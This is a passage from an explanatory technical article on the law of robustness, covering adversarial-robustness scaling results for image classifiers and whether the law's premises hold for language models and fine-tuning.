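The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset become. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. The three judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some plainly showed another. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5%. If people also recognise every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole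 attacked test set is about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. Three people from one team are a small sample, but part of the apparent shortfall seems to come from the test itself, since changes of 8/255 can alter what a small picture shows.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level accuracy by scaling up current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

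Progress since then has been modest. RobustBench is a public ranking of networks tested with a standard set of attacks. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network under the 8/255 limit had a robust accuracy of 75.3% and an accuracy of 93.6% on unchanged images, and the newest entry in that category dated from 2024. Bunzel also compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages in per cent, and the last column is in percentage points.

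| Bunzel: test set and limit on changes | Robust networks | Accuracy, no change | Robust accuracy | Gap to ordinary networks, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unchanged test images, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%. Most of the labels the robust network gets wrong are therefore predictable from the image, so it has failed to learn part of the true rule. The gap in the last column does not come from leaving noisy labels unfitted, and the law of robustness does not cover this failure.

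Networks trained without any defence also tend to become more robust as they get larger. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of tests designed to fool the models by 13.4%, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. The larger effect of model size is consistent with the direction of the law, but the tests used random changes, masked regions, image corruptions and shifts in style, which are much weaker than worst-case changes. The models also differed in architecture and training method. Some trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data, and Zimmerli concludes that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale.

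For a long time, networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant did not benefit from size as other networks did. According to Hu and colleagues, most had at most 32 million parameters, often failed to fit even CIFAR-100, and improved little when made larger. Hu and colleagues' design kept improving on ImageNet up to billions of parameters, so the earlier plateau was probably due to the older methods rather than a limit on what size can achieve.

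### Language models and the premises of the law

The assumption of noisy labels fits language modeling better than image classification. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Several words could follow "the cat sat on the", and the preceding text doesn't determine which one the author chose. Language models train with cross-entropy, so the noise level is the conditional entropy of the next token.

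The law also assumes independent examples. Peter's extension to Markov chains allows dependent inputs, as long as the labels vary independently once all the inputs are fixed. Running text violates this condition because the token the model must predict at one position is part of the input at the next. Fixing all the inputs therefore fixes nearly all the labels. Counting only one prediction per document would restore approximate independence, but n would then be the number of documents, and the bound would apply only to the fit on those predictions.

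The number of possible outputs weakens the bound further. The cross-entropy version by Das and colleagues has a factor of 1/K for K classes, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes the lower bound on the slope 50,000 times smaller. They also assume a minimum probability for each class, which would have to hold for every token after every text.

A small change to a text has no obvious definition. One option is to measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. But the embeddings are learned during training, so their scale is arbitrary, which makes the Lipschitz constant arbitrary too.

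Alternatively, one can define the distance between two texts of T tokens as the share of positions at which they differ. Peter's theorems allow this if smooth functions of the text stay close to their means. If tokens were independent, this would follow from a standard inequality for functions that change little when one input changes. The ratio d/c would then be 4T, so a text of 1,000 tokens would have an effective dimension of about 4,000. But real tokens are far from independent. For example, the share of French words in a text has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in this distance, yet it is near 0 for English texts and near 1 for French ones. Languages and topics form separate clusters, and the version of the law for mixtures requires more examples for each cluster.

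Smoothness in this distance is also an unsuitable goal, because replacing "now" with "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If changing one token out of T changes the correct label from +1 to −1, the correct rule has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2T. A model that answers such cases correctly has to be steep, even if it has fitted no noise.

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. Von Berg and colleagues, citing Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), point out that attention in general has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose three positions hold the numbers t, M and −M. The layer's output at the first position is a weighted average of the three, and the weight of each number x is proportional to exp(t·x). At t = 0 all weights are equal and the output is zero. Raising t slightly moves weight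 from −M to M, and the output rises at a rate of (2M² + 1)/3. This slope is 67 for M = 10 and about 6,700 for M = 100, and it grows without limit as M increases.

If the inputs are bounded, as the embeddings of a fixed vocabulary are, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant and the law can still apply. If they are unbounded and the constant is infinite, any lower bound on it holds trivially. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their theorem suits transformers better because it uses the distance to the decision boundary, which does not require a finite Lipschitz constant. However, the sharper version of the theorem assumes that the inputs fill a connected region, which sequences of tokens do not.

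### Can a language model fit the noise in its training text?

Von Berg and colleagues describe current language models as "deep in the overparameterized interpolation regime", with enough capacity to bring the training loss close to zero. If so, the law's main premise would hold. However, the usual way of training these models suggests that it does not. Bartoldson and colleagues note that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose scaling laws for language models are widely used, trained on most of their text only once. In a single pass, the loss on each passage is computed before the model trains on it, so the recorded training loss is a loss on new text and on average cannot be below the noise level. The finished model may fit the same text slightly better, because it has since trained on it.

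How much better depends on the model's capacity, and one can estimate the limit with the same union bound as in the law's proof. A language model gives a probability to the entire training text of n tokens. If its loss is ε bits per token below that of the true source of the text, it gives the text 2^(nε) times the probability that the source does. A model chosen before seeing the text achieves this with probability at most 2^(−nε), by Markov's inequality. If each of the p parameters has b bits, there are at most 2^(bp) models. For one of them to fit this well by chance, nε can hardly exceed bp, so that

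ε ≤ bp/n, approximately.

This limit holds for any number of passes and does not assume that the tokens are independent. Bartoldson and colleagues give the size of one version of Llama, a family of language models from Meta, as 6.7 billion parameters and its training text as about a trillion tokens. With 16 bits per parameter, this model can fit the text at most about 0.11 bits per token below the noise level. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built according to their scaling laws, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so its limit is 0.8 bits per token. If, for example, the unpredictable part of a token is 2 bits, interpolation requires ε = 2, and neither model could come close.

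Von Berg and colleagues' description is more plausible if one counts passages instead of tokens. A trillion tokens make about 500 million passages of 2,048 tokens, so the Llama model has 14 parameters per passage. But each passage contains 2,048 tokens to predict, and near-zero training loss means predicting almost all of them. A model can use little of its capacity to memorise passages that occur many times in the training text, because further copies add no new noise.

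It is therefore unclear whether the law applies to language models even in principle. They may fit their training text slightly below the noise level, but verifying this would require knowing the entropy of the text to within a fraction of a bit per token.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning, which trains a language model further on a small set of examples for one task, can come much closer to the law's setting. If the task is to sort texts into two classes, each text has a single label, annotators get some labels wrong, and the model can fit those wrong labels over several passes through the data.

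Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters represents each token by 4,096 numbers and is fine-tuned on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each. Each input then has about 2.1 million coordinates, so nd is at most about 2.1 billion, and less if the effective dimension is lower. The model has more than three times as many parameters, so √(nd/p) is below 1. The bound therefore imposes no meaningful constraint, though the fine-tuned model may still be fragile.

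Many people fine-tune only a small number of added weights and keep the rest of the model fixed. The fixed weights do not count towards p, because they were set before the new examples were drawn. With 4 million adjustable weights, √(nd/p) is about 23 if every coordinate counts towards d. With an effective dimension of 100, nd is only 100,000 and the bound again imposes no constraint. Which figure is more accurate depends on how much smooth functions of the embedded texts vary within each topic and language.
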